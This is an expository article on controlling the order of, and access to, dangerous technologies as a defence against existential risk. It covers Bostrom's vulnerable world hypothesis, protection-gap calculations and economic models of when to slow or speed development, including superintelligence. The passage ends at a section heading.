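# Controlling the order of, and access to, dangerous technologies as a defence against existential risk, and how far it can be relied on

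## The strategy and the argument for it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used the term to separate such risks from disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential disaster even if it did not kill everyone. Bostrom thought the greatest existential risks of the next couple of centuries come from advanced technology. His subjective opinion was that it would be a mistake to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added that on many theories of value even a small reduction in the risk has enormous expected value,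 which helps to explain why people who share his outlook will consider expensive and intrusive remedies.

One such remedy is to control technology itself, by making protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones and regulating the dangerous ones so strictly that even very rich people cannot obtain them. A dangerous technology here is one whose use, deliberate or mistaken, could cause a civilization-scale catastrophe. A protective technology lowers the risk from another technology by making it safer, defending against it or replacing it. *Risk-sensitive innovation*, an article on managing the timing of new technologies, makes the same three-way division and uses low-emission energy, which replaces fossil fuels, as its model. A vaccine defends against a pathogen, and a self-replicating machine that stops working without some rare chemical is safer than one that can run without it.

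Whether a technology belongs under either heading depends partly on what else exists. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives the example of fire, which is much easier to live with in a society that has fire-retardant materials, fire engines and building laws.

### Timing and access

The strategy has two parts. The first is to slow work on dangerous technologies and speed up work on protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. The second is to restrict who may use a dangerous technology once it exists.

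In 2002, Bostrom proposed controlling both the order in which dangerous technologies arrive and access to them. He turned to timing because he doubted that bans would work. He thought governments probably could not stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast it comes and perhaps what comes before it. To argue for controlling access, he used a hypothetical case in which a leading nanotechnology laboratory has just built a general assembler, a machine that constructs objects atom by atom from a design. With an assembler, dangerous self-replicating devices are much easier to make than any defence against them, and other laboratories are close to building assemblers of their own. Bostrom proposed stopping assemblers from spreading until reliable countermeasures were in place, through limits on their use, thorough monitoring and,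 as a last resort, force against a state that refused to take part.

Bostrom suggested a milder version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. Customers would still get their DNA, and the companies would see what they ordered.

Both parts of the strategy address the protection gap, the time between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the arrival of adequate protection against it. Work on timing shortens the gap, and access restrictions have to hold for as long as it lasts. There would be little need for restrictions if protection came first. If no protection is possible, which Bostrom thinks may be the case for nuclear weapons, the restrictions can never safely end.

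### Relinquishment and product safety rules

Neither part of the strategy means giving up technology. Bostrom rejects giving it up because that would work only if invention stopped almost everywhere, and because a permanent halt would itself be an existential catastrophe in which humanity never realised its potential.

The best-known call for relinquishment was narrower. In Wired (2000), the software engineer Bill Joy proposed limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He meant work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics that could lead to destructive self-replication. He did not object to rice engineered to contain vitamin A, provided its developers took proper care. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons.

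Joy disagrees with the strategy about whether protection is possible. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere itself. He concluded that defences against these technologies would come too late or would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. On that view, waiting would not make the technologies safer, so the only option is to stop developing them. The strategy of controlling order and access assumes that protection is possible, and it lets authorised people use the technology in the meantime. The two positions overlap, though, because Bostrom also wants researchers to leave some things alone, including laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce.

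Ordinary product safety rules work differently, by trial and error. A regulator typically lets a product be sold, watches for harm, and tightens the standard or bans the product when harm appears. Some rules, such as those for medicines, require tests before sale, but these are also trials, in which a failure hurts a limited number of people. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody is left to learn from the error. Product rules also tolerate a good deal of evasion. His example was ozone-destroying chemicals, for which imperfectly enforced regulation may be enough, whereas a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could end humanity. Liability can't solve the problem either. Joy's essay in Wired cites David Forrest's argument that no developer could ever cover the cost of a destroyed biosphere, so strict liability would in theory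 forbid the work altogether.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The case for such controls begins with a conjecture about future inventions, which Bostrom stated formally in 2019. In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must destroy itself. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* counts his speech as an early version of Bostrom's idea.

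Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck because he sees no sign that technology policy has been especially careful or wise.

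Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he then persuades the American government to close the country's physics departments. Some of the dismissed physicists work out the reason, and scientists abroad make the discovery on their own. After the first cities burn, governments try to confiscate the materials, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In the version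 Bostrom describes as optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, subject to informers, police raids and summary execution.

In reality, a fact about materials prevented this. Energy was never the obstacle. Nielsen calculates that the energy in one kilotonne of explosive yield would cost on the order of $50,000 if bought as electricity, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Nobody in 1933 could have known whether a cheaper route existed.

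The hypothesis generalises from the example. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
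- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom names these few the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts longer than a decade. He deliberately sets this threshold below extinction because he thinks that harm on this scale could already justify drastic measures. A world that is vulnerable in his sense could still recover from the worst that happened to it, so anyone who uses the hypothesis to argue about existential risk must also give a reason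 to think that the damage would be permanent.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have incentives to, as nuclear rivals would if whoever struck first escaped retaliation. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each gain from a slightly damaging act and the damage adds up to devastation, as it might if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning, well-coordinated people cause devastation by accident.

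Denying access is most obviously useful in Type-1 cases. How easy a technology must be to use before it threatens civilization depends on how much harm one use does. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but that civilization would probably last only a few years if the same team could, in the same time, make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. Access restrictions do less against the other types, because the states in a Type-2a case are likely to be the ones that grant authorisation, and in a Type-0 case the authorised users are themselves the danger. Bostrom looks to much stronger preventive policing and global governance for protection against all the types.

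Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to feel at all confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which cheap inventions capable of wiping out civilization are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and he treats the two as ends of a continuum. He also points out that both are hard to test. Such a catastrophe would refute the friendly view, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable, and Bostrom's hypothesis covers all possible technologies, far more than anyone could explore. Nielsen suggests that people's beliefs about it depend a good deal on their training. A physicist who has studied chain reactions expects nastier surprises from nature than an economist does.

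### The argument in six premises

The strategy requires only that the danger of devastation is real and that control reduces it enough to outweigh the drawbacks of control. It does not require the full hypothesis, which holds that devastation is extremely likely by default. The argument for the strategy has six premises and concludes that governments and funders can lower existential risk by steering the order in which technologies are developed and restricting access to the dangerous ones.

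1. *Some attainable technologies would be catastrophic in enough hands.* If this is false, the world is friendly in Nielsen's sense, and the strategy gives up useful research and some freedom for nothing. The words "in enough hands" matter too. A technology that is dangerous only when a great power holds it calls for diplomacy between great powers, and keeping it from everyone else would leave most of the danger in place.

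2. *People can change the order in which technologies arrive, and doing so lowers the risk.* This premise can fail in two ways. Inventions might come in a fixed sequence whatever funders and regulators do, and then the effort is wasted. Or the order might be adjustable without any gain in safety, for example because work on the protective technology also brings the dangerous one closer. Bostrom allows for this when he imagines elastic bands between some of the balls, so that whoever pulls out one drags others along. If the premise fails, access restriction has to carry the whole load.

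3. *People can recognise the dangerous technologies in time.* In the original urn the colour of every ball comes as a complete surprise, and Bostrom concedes that differential technological development makes no sense there. He therefore gives the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that a careful hand has some warning. Without such clues a regulator must restrict research in general or wait until the ball is out. Mistakes in the other direction also cost something, since a false alarm can delay a vaccine as easily as a weapon.

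4. *Authorities can deny access to everyone unauthorised, the rich included.* A high price keeps most people away from a technology and does nothing to stop a billionaire, who can buy the equipment, hire the staff and move to a country with laxer rules. How much a partial success is worth depends on how many destructive users it takes to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows that number beforehand. Bostrom estimates, on these grounds, that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

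The same arithmetic applies to access. Suppose that 10,000 people, a little more than one in a million of the world's population, would use a technology to destroy. Suppose also that the number of people needed for devastation lies between 1 and 10,000, with the chance spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Shutting out half of the 10,000 then prevents devastation in about 7.5 per cent of cases (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4). Shutting out 90 per cent prevents it in 25 per cent of cases, and shutting out 99 per cent prevents it in 50 per cent, but if one person is enough, all 10,000 must be shut out.

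5. *Authorities can enforce the restrictions for long enough.* Long enough means until protection is in place. If enforcement gives way earlier, the restrictions have postponed the danger, which may still be worth something, but the people they were meant to stop obtain the technology while everyone else is defenceless. Bostrom warned in 2002 that once many parties share a secret or a technology, it becomes extremely hard to prevent further spread. A lapse of a few months could therefore be impossible to reverse.

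6. *Those who run the scheme will use it for its purpose.* The other premises, when they fail, mostly leave the world with the risk it already had, plus the cost of trying. A failure here can create a new one. The people in charge would hold technologies that nobody else may have, together with the means to detect and punish anyone who tried to get them. Bostrom grants that if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good. A permanent loss of that kind could meet the definition of an existential catastrophe, in which case the scheme would have brought about the sort of outcome it existed to prevent.

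Not every measure depends on all the premises. A foundation can pay for vaccines and better air filters without policing anyone, and the case for doing so needs the first two premises and a rough version of the third. A government that restricts DNA synthesis to a few licensed companies depends heavily on the last four, and also on the second if it plans to lift the restriction eventually.

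## How a safer order would lower the risk

Premise 2 is that people can change when technologies arrive relative to one another, and that doing so lowers the risk. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg traces the practice, which is much older than the theory, to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. They also developed methods of defensive warfare and taught them to threatened cities, hoping to make aggression impractical.

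### Sequence and relative pace

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes both the 2002 and 2019 versions of Bostrom's principle of differential technological development. The 2002 version included slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies, which Bostrom changed in 2019 to slowing their development. This means intervening earlier, during research, when people know less about what a technology will do. The 2019 version also favours technologies that protect against natural dangers.

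Either version could be read as a timetable under which nobody may have the dangerous technology until the protection works. Bostrom's 2002 proposal for nanotechnology came close to this. For biotechnology, he asked only that governments promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological warfare agents as much as possible.

Most later authors also want a change in relative pace. *Risk-sensitive innovation*, which Sandbrink and colleagues published in *Science and Public Policy* in 2024, is the academic version of the principle. It treats technologies as a portfolio in which they affect one another's risks, and recommends using those effects by delaying some technologies and advancing others. This requires anticipating impacts and changing timing, and the article concludes that both are sometimes possible. An earlier version, *Differential technology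 development* (2022), adds that the approach can help even late in the spread of a harmful technology, which a strict timetable would not allow for. Cheap solar panels, for example, arrived more than a century after the first coal-fired power stations and still lower the risk from climate change.

Changing the pace of development is easier than getting everyone to keep to a timetable, but it would only narrow the protection gap. A timetable that everyone kept would remove the gap.

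### If everything gets invented anyway

One objection is that people will invent the dangerous technologies sooner or later whatever anyone does. Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, a careful version of this idea, holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg's example is Charles Babbage, who conceived a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have met the tolerances. The conjecture covers capabilities rather than particular machines, because there are far more possible machines than anyone could ever build. It assumes only that somebody in a large population will eventually want the capability and be able to get it, not that technology has a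 will of its own.

If the conjecture is true, a permanent ban on a feasible weapon will eventually fail. But the conjecture does not determine when technologies arrive, so two that are certain to be developed can still come in either order, and the risk depends on how many years separate them.

Sandberg gives two reasons for thinking that the dates when technologies arrive are not fixed. Some inventions appear long after people could first have made them, as semaphore systems for long-distance messages did. Many others develop slowly and independently of each other, so small differences in funding or interest determine which comes first. Funding cannot reverse every sequence, however, since a telescope needs clear glass and a telegraph needs electricity. A technology that arrives early can also have lasting effects, because it attracts investment, sets technical standards and shapes the law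 that applies to later technologies. A protective technology that gains a lead of a few years may therefore keep some of its advantage after its rival appears.

His best example is a counterfactual in which vaccines are developed before long ocean voyages. He argues that this would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come later. Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older.

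The example shows how much the order of technologies can matter, but it assumes that the colonists would have given the vaccine to people whose land they wanted. Nielsen points out that people can turn a vaccine into a weapon by withholding it from a group, and mentions historical cases in which invaders supposedly spread smallpox on purpose, relying on their own immunity. Sandberg's other counterfactual, in which space rockets come before nuclear weapons and settlements beyond Earth could survive a nuclear war, is less persuasive, because the first nuclear powers would also have had the means to send their bombs across an ocean.

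### Three protective technologies

*Permissive action links*, a safety technology that the United States began to use in the 1960s, are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. According to Sandberg, military resentment delayed them for many years, and the codes may deliberately have been set to all zeros. He draws the engineers' lesson that security works badly when it is added late. The timing of a safety feature within a single project can matter as much as the timing of whole technologies.

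*Quantum-safe encryption* is a defensive technology. Sandberg expects fully developed quantum computers to crack nearly all current encryption, and the US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to install replacements before that happens. The replacements have to be in place well before such computers exist, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them later. This is a favourable case for defence because the threat comes from a known kind of computation, so designers know what the encryption has to withstand, and because an organisation can protect its own messages by installing the new encryption without anyone's permission.

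*Solar power* is a substitute technology, and the best evidence that deliberate effort can change when protection arrives. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the cumulative volume shipped. Ten doublings at that rate bring the price down to about 11 per cent of where it started. Since the fall depends on how many modules manufacturers have shipped, a government that brings sales forward also makes solar power competitive with coal sooner. Substitutes also give people little reason to evade the scheme, because those who wanted electricity still get it. That advantage disappears when the user wants the harm itself, since nobody can offer a would-be mass murderer a safe substitute for a pathogen.

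Sandberg borrows three conditions for a successful technological fix from Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson. The fix should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to judge the result by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and research should be improving a standard technical core that already exists. Solar power and encryption satisfy all three. Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are indirect and hard to predict. This is a problem for the strategy because AI, which worries its advocates a great deal, is a general-purpose technology.

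### The protection gap in numbers

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives before adequate protection against it, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent in each year of the gap and zero afterwards. The cumulative risk over a gap of *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 26 per cent for 30 years and about 9.6 per cent for 10 years. Closing the gap 20 years earlier therefore removes more than 16 percentage points of risk, even though people invent the same technologies in both cases.

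Access restrictions lower the other number in the formula, the yearly hazard. If they halved it to 0.5 per cent, the 30-year gap would carry a risk of about 14 per cent, and the 10-year gap about 5 per cent. The two parts of the strategy therefore reinforce each other. These figures simplify by assuming a constant hazard. If the dangerous technology becomes cheaper and more familiar over time, the last years of the gap are the most dangerous, and shortening it reduces the risk by more than these figures show. The end of the gap is also hard to date precisely. Bostrom regards a vulnerability as closed when protection becomes reasonably affordable, which may be long after somebody has shown that the protection works.

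A restriction has no benefit if it delays the protection as much as the dangerous technology. Suppose the dangerous technology would arrive in 2040 and the protection in 2070. If a restriction delays both by 15 years, the gap runs from 2055 to 2085 and the risk is still 26 per cent. This could easily happen where the same laboratories do both kinds of work, or where researchers need samples of the dangerous technology to test a defence.

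Slowing all research is worse. If the danger is 20 years away and the protection is 50, halving the speed of all research puts them 40 and 100 years away. The gap doubles to 60 years, and the cumulative risk rises to 45 per cent. Delay may still help if something other than research takes time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic analysis of how fast to scale up a new technology, gives the example of legal rules and economic policies, which governments need time to put into effect.

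Protection may also be imperfect, in which case the risk after the gap can eventually exceed the risk during it. A residual hazard of 0.1 per cent a year is a tenth of the hazard during the gap, but over 1,000 years it adds up to about 63 per cent. If 1,000 such years follow the gap, the total risk is about 73 per cent with a 30-year gap and 67 per cent with a 10-year gap. The shorter gap then lowers the total risk by only 6 percentage points, compared with 16 if there were no hazard afterwards. Someone who cares mainly about the next century can ignore this, but the case for giving existential risk priority rests on the value of a very long future, and securing that future requires the yearly hazard to keep falling. If it started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the risk over all future time would be about 18 per cent.

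### Slowing the danger and speeding the protection

Delaying the dangerous technology by a year lowers the calculated risk as much as developing the protection a year earlier, but the two require cooperation from very different numbers of people.

A delay needs almost everyone's cooperation because of the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful step that any one actor can take alone becomes more likely as the number of actors grows, even if all of them mean well. Suppose that developing some technology would be a mistake, but each capable laboratory has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent with five laboratories and 88 per cent with 20. Sandberg observes that the curse becomes a blessing for protective work. If each of 20 funders has an independent 10 per cent chance of seeing the value of a neglected vaccine,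 there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one pays to start the work, though finishing it may take more than one funder.

Sandberg also thinks that speeding up protective technologies is politically easier than slowing dangerous ones, because researchers resist any threat to their field's funding and welcome new grants. But he expects this approach to fail where people see money for protection as money taken from someone else.

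In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could slow only harmful technologies, because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is impossible to separate "the lions from the lambs". He thought that military secrecy lasted perhaps half a decade, and that any attempt to divide a technological field into useful and harmful subjects would probably fail within a decade. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes this argument in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) and replies that several years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. Even without that assumption, cutting a 30-year gap by five years lowers the cumulative risk from 26 to 22 per cent, if the risk is 1 per cent a year.

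Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly in 2002. An imperfect ban may still be useful, just as a lock is worth fitting even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen suggests that public opposition stopped or considerably delayed certain nuclear technologies, without any direct ban, by making them expensive to develop. If so, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on politics. Bans have a mixed record overall, but delay is possible in at least some cases.

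Speeding up protective technologies is also difficult. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg warns against treating them as models, because each grew out of a national security race and consumed a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget. Few protective technologies will get that kind of support. Sandberg sees better opportunities in neglected or unglamorous work, such as vaccines against whole classes of pathogens and better screening of genetic sequences ordered from DNA companies. Money also achieves more at certain stages of a technology's development. The first studies in a new research area tend to yield the most knowledge, while some products need heavy investment before their performance improves much.

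In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a programme he calls defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. It would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, preferably ones that work without a central authority whose power people would have to fear. Buterin differs somewhat from Bostrom, who in 2002 listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing as vigorously as possible.

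*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defensive acceleration could make it safe for governments to regulate AI only lightly, because the defences would have to be good enough against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. If there were five kinds, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of adequate defences, the chance of adequate defences against all five would be only 59 per cent. This is a serious objection to the hope that defence will make restrictions unnecessary, but a much weaker objection to using both, since each defence that works lets governments lift one restriction. The paper itself accepts that defensive acceleration might avoid some of the risks.

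### State risks and step risks

The gap calculation treats danger as something that builds up with time. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this kind of danger a state risk and distinguishes it from a step risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) explains that a state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition. The chance of a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, for example, accumulates for as long as people have no protection against it. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from passing through a dangerous event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in practically every field. Taking longer to reach the event does not in itself add to a step risk, and may lower it if people use the time to prepare.

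Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity should get superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. People will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, but a superintelligence that turned out well could help with most of the other dangers. It could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, so that less time would pass between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed one main exception, for people who think the safest route to superintelligence is to copy human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

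Suppose that superintelligence carries a step risk of 10 per cent and nanotechnology one of 5 per cent, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Developing superintelligence first then gives a total risk of 10 per cent, while developing nanotechnology first gives 14.5 per cent, because both risks have to be faced. This advantage disappears if rushing to build superintelligence first raises its risk to 14.5 per cent or more.

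Nielsen also questions whether superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology. If it helps attackers more than defenders, it makes the problem worse. He suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence as protective. In 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI. Now the reverse is true, which suggests that opinions about the right order depend partly on which danger people are worried about at the time. Even so, he has gradually come to think it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop protective technologies at all.

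Whether to hurry or wait depends on how fast each kind of risk changes. In August 2022, McAleese roughly guessed that superintelligence built at that time would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. All natural risks together amount to about 0.0001 per cent a year, so if they were the only other danger, delay would clearly be safer. He concluded that people should hurry only if each year without superintelligence added more than about 1 per cent of risk from other causes.

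The threshold should be somewhat higher, because a catastrophe from another cause changes the outcome only if superintelligence would have gone well. If a year's delay raises the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 51 per cent, a proportional gain of 2 per cent, waiting lowers the total risk as long as the risk from other causes is below about 2 per cent a year. This agrees with a 2021 model by Binder, described in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. Nobody has a good measurement of either quantity, and McAleese's guesses predate the AI systems now in use.

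### Economic models of delay

Economists have put the same trade-off into formal models, and reach conclusions that look contradictory until one compares their assumptions.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) find that accelerating technological development equally in all sectors usually lowers the chance that a man-made existential catastrophe ever happens, although it may raise the risk in the short run. One reason is that faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology, just as halving the speed of all research doubled the gap in the case above. The other is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk can then rise as a society grows richer and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and faster growth makes the fall come sooner. Acceleration typically raises the total risk only if policy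 fails badly enough or if speed itself is dangerous.

Clancy reports some evidence that wealth shifts priorities towards safety. The share of research spending that goes to health has been rising, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has climbed sharply since 1970. These trends mostly concern harms to the people who pay for the protection. An existential risk threatens everyone, so each country can leave the expense to others. Carl Shulman, quoted in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, made the related criticism that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model treats safety policy as a single collective decision by the whole world about consumption and danger. This criticism weakens the argument from wealth but not the argument from time, which does not depend on wise policy.

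Step risks, such as those from experiments that are dangerous in themselves, change the result. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner on such experiments. If growth only brings the experiments forward, the cumulative risk stays the same. If the yearly hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, faster growth increases the risk. Suppose one experiment a year carries a yearly hazard of 0.1 per cent, and doubling the rate quadruples that hazard. Ten experiments then carry a total risk of about 1 per cent if spread over ten years and about 2 per cent if done in five. There can therefore be a safest speed of growth, but it is above zero as long as any state risk exists. The abstract of the later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), describes the safest rate as typically positive and possibly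 high.

The model accelerates all sectors equally, while the strategy depends on favouring some over others, so the model is not evidence against slowing only the dangerous technologies. It does show that a government that cannot tell dangerous technologies from safe ones, and slows everything as a precaution, may increase the risk.

Clancy's model weighs the benefits of spending on science against the danger of engineered pathogens. Science makes people richer and healthier, and he estimates that money spent on it does about 70 times as much good as giving the same amount to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science also brings forward what he calls the time of perils, when the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe jumps because more people can design deadly viruses. In his model, the benefits outweigh the harm if the new dangers have no chance of ending civilization and raise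 annual mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points, or roughly 12 million additional deaths a year at the present world population.

Clancy bases his estimate of the danger on a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks and revised their estimates. About half were subject experts and half were superforecasters, who had a good record on short-term questions. The median expert gave a 10.25 per cent chance that by 2100 a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave 4 per cent. Clancy calculates that both groups' forecasts imply extra deaths well below his break-even figure.

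The answer changes when extinction is considered, because the two groups' forecasts are much further apart. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. If the experts are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, accelerating science does more harm than good in one version of the model. If the superforecasters are right, only someone who values the long-run future very highly should object to accelerating science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. However, his model compares faster science with science at its present pace, and he says he is not considering a programme to slow it down. The important result for the strategy is that the answer depends on the extinction risk, and informed people's estimates of it differ by a factor of more than 100.

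*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the strongest case for adopting a new technology slowly. In its model, the technology raises growth in every sector that adopts it, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one lowers the probability μ that it will come, following dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. A planner should let a sector adopt the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster.

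In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and a sector has an even chance of being stuck with the technology. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the new one at 2.6 per cent, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new one grows at 3.8 per cent, the best path takes almost 60. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because higher future growth reduces the loss from a short wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the published version (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024), limits this result to cases where the social damage is large.

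Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping a new technology out of the sectors where it could do most harm until a fixed date. In their model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and they may begin in those sectors. Their proposal controls the order in which a technology is used, which a regulator may find easier than controlling the order in which technologies are invented.

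In Acemoglu and Lensman's model the old technology is safe, so the only drawback of waiting is lost output, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's the world is already dangerous and waiting prolongs the danger. This difference explains most of the disagreement. Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out protective technology, and acknowledge that faster adoption could become optimal if regulation or something else prevented misuse. *Technology Speed Limits* shows how a similar model can include protection. In it, a harmful technology can become harmless, at a rate that may fall as people use it on a larger scale. Waiting then has a second benefit, because it gives people time to make the technology safe while the problem is still small.

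Bostrom returns to the timing of superintelligence in his 2026 working paper, considering only the interests of people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and lets medicine hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching at once lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

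Waiting can still be better than launching at once, because safety research continues in the meantime. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Very fast progress favours an early launch because little waiting is needed, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little. In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it. In many cases the best plan is then to move quickly until the system is ready and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. This differs from slowing AI research in general, and it only works if whoever has the system can wait.

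He also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Computing hardware may keep improving during a pause, so that progress is explosive when it ends. The apparatus needed to enforce a pause may also push the world towards totalitarianism. The paper does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes are.

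In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. This is a little unfair, because the paper recommends a pause, but much of its case for speed does come from leaving out people not yet born. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his forum post introducing the paper, Bostrom says he set aside a planned companion analysis aimed at minimising existential risk and may never write it. His 2003 work, which he cites in the paper, showed that when future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

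## Recognising dangerous technologies in time

Premise 3 is that people can recognise dangerous technologies in time to do something about them. The standard reason for doubting it is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, funders and regulators could change its course cheaply, but nobody knows much about what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, companies have invested in it and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Sandberg adds that attempts to restrict a technology usually have a strong interest group behind them, and such groups rarely know about the technology when they could influence it most.

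The dilemma describes a tendency, which may have exceptions. Premise 3 requires only some period in which people know enough to act and can still act easily. How much they need to know depends on the measure. A government that wants to ban an experiment, for instance, has to specify which one.

### When foresight works

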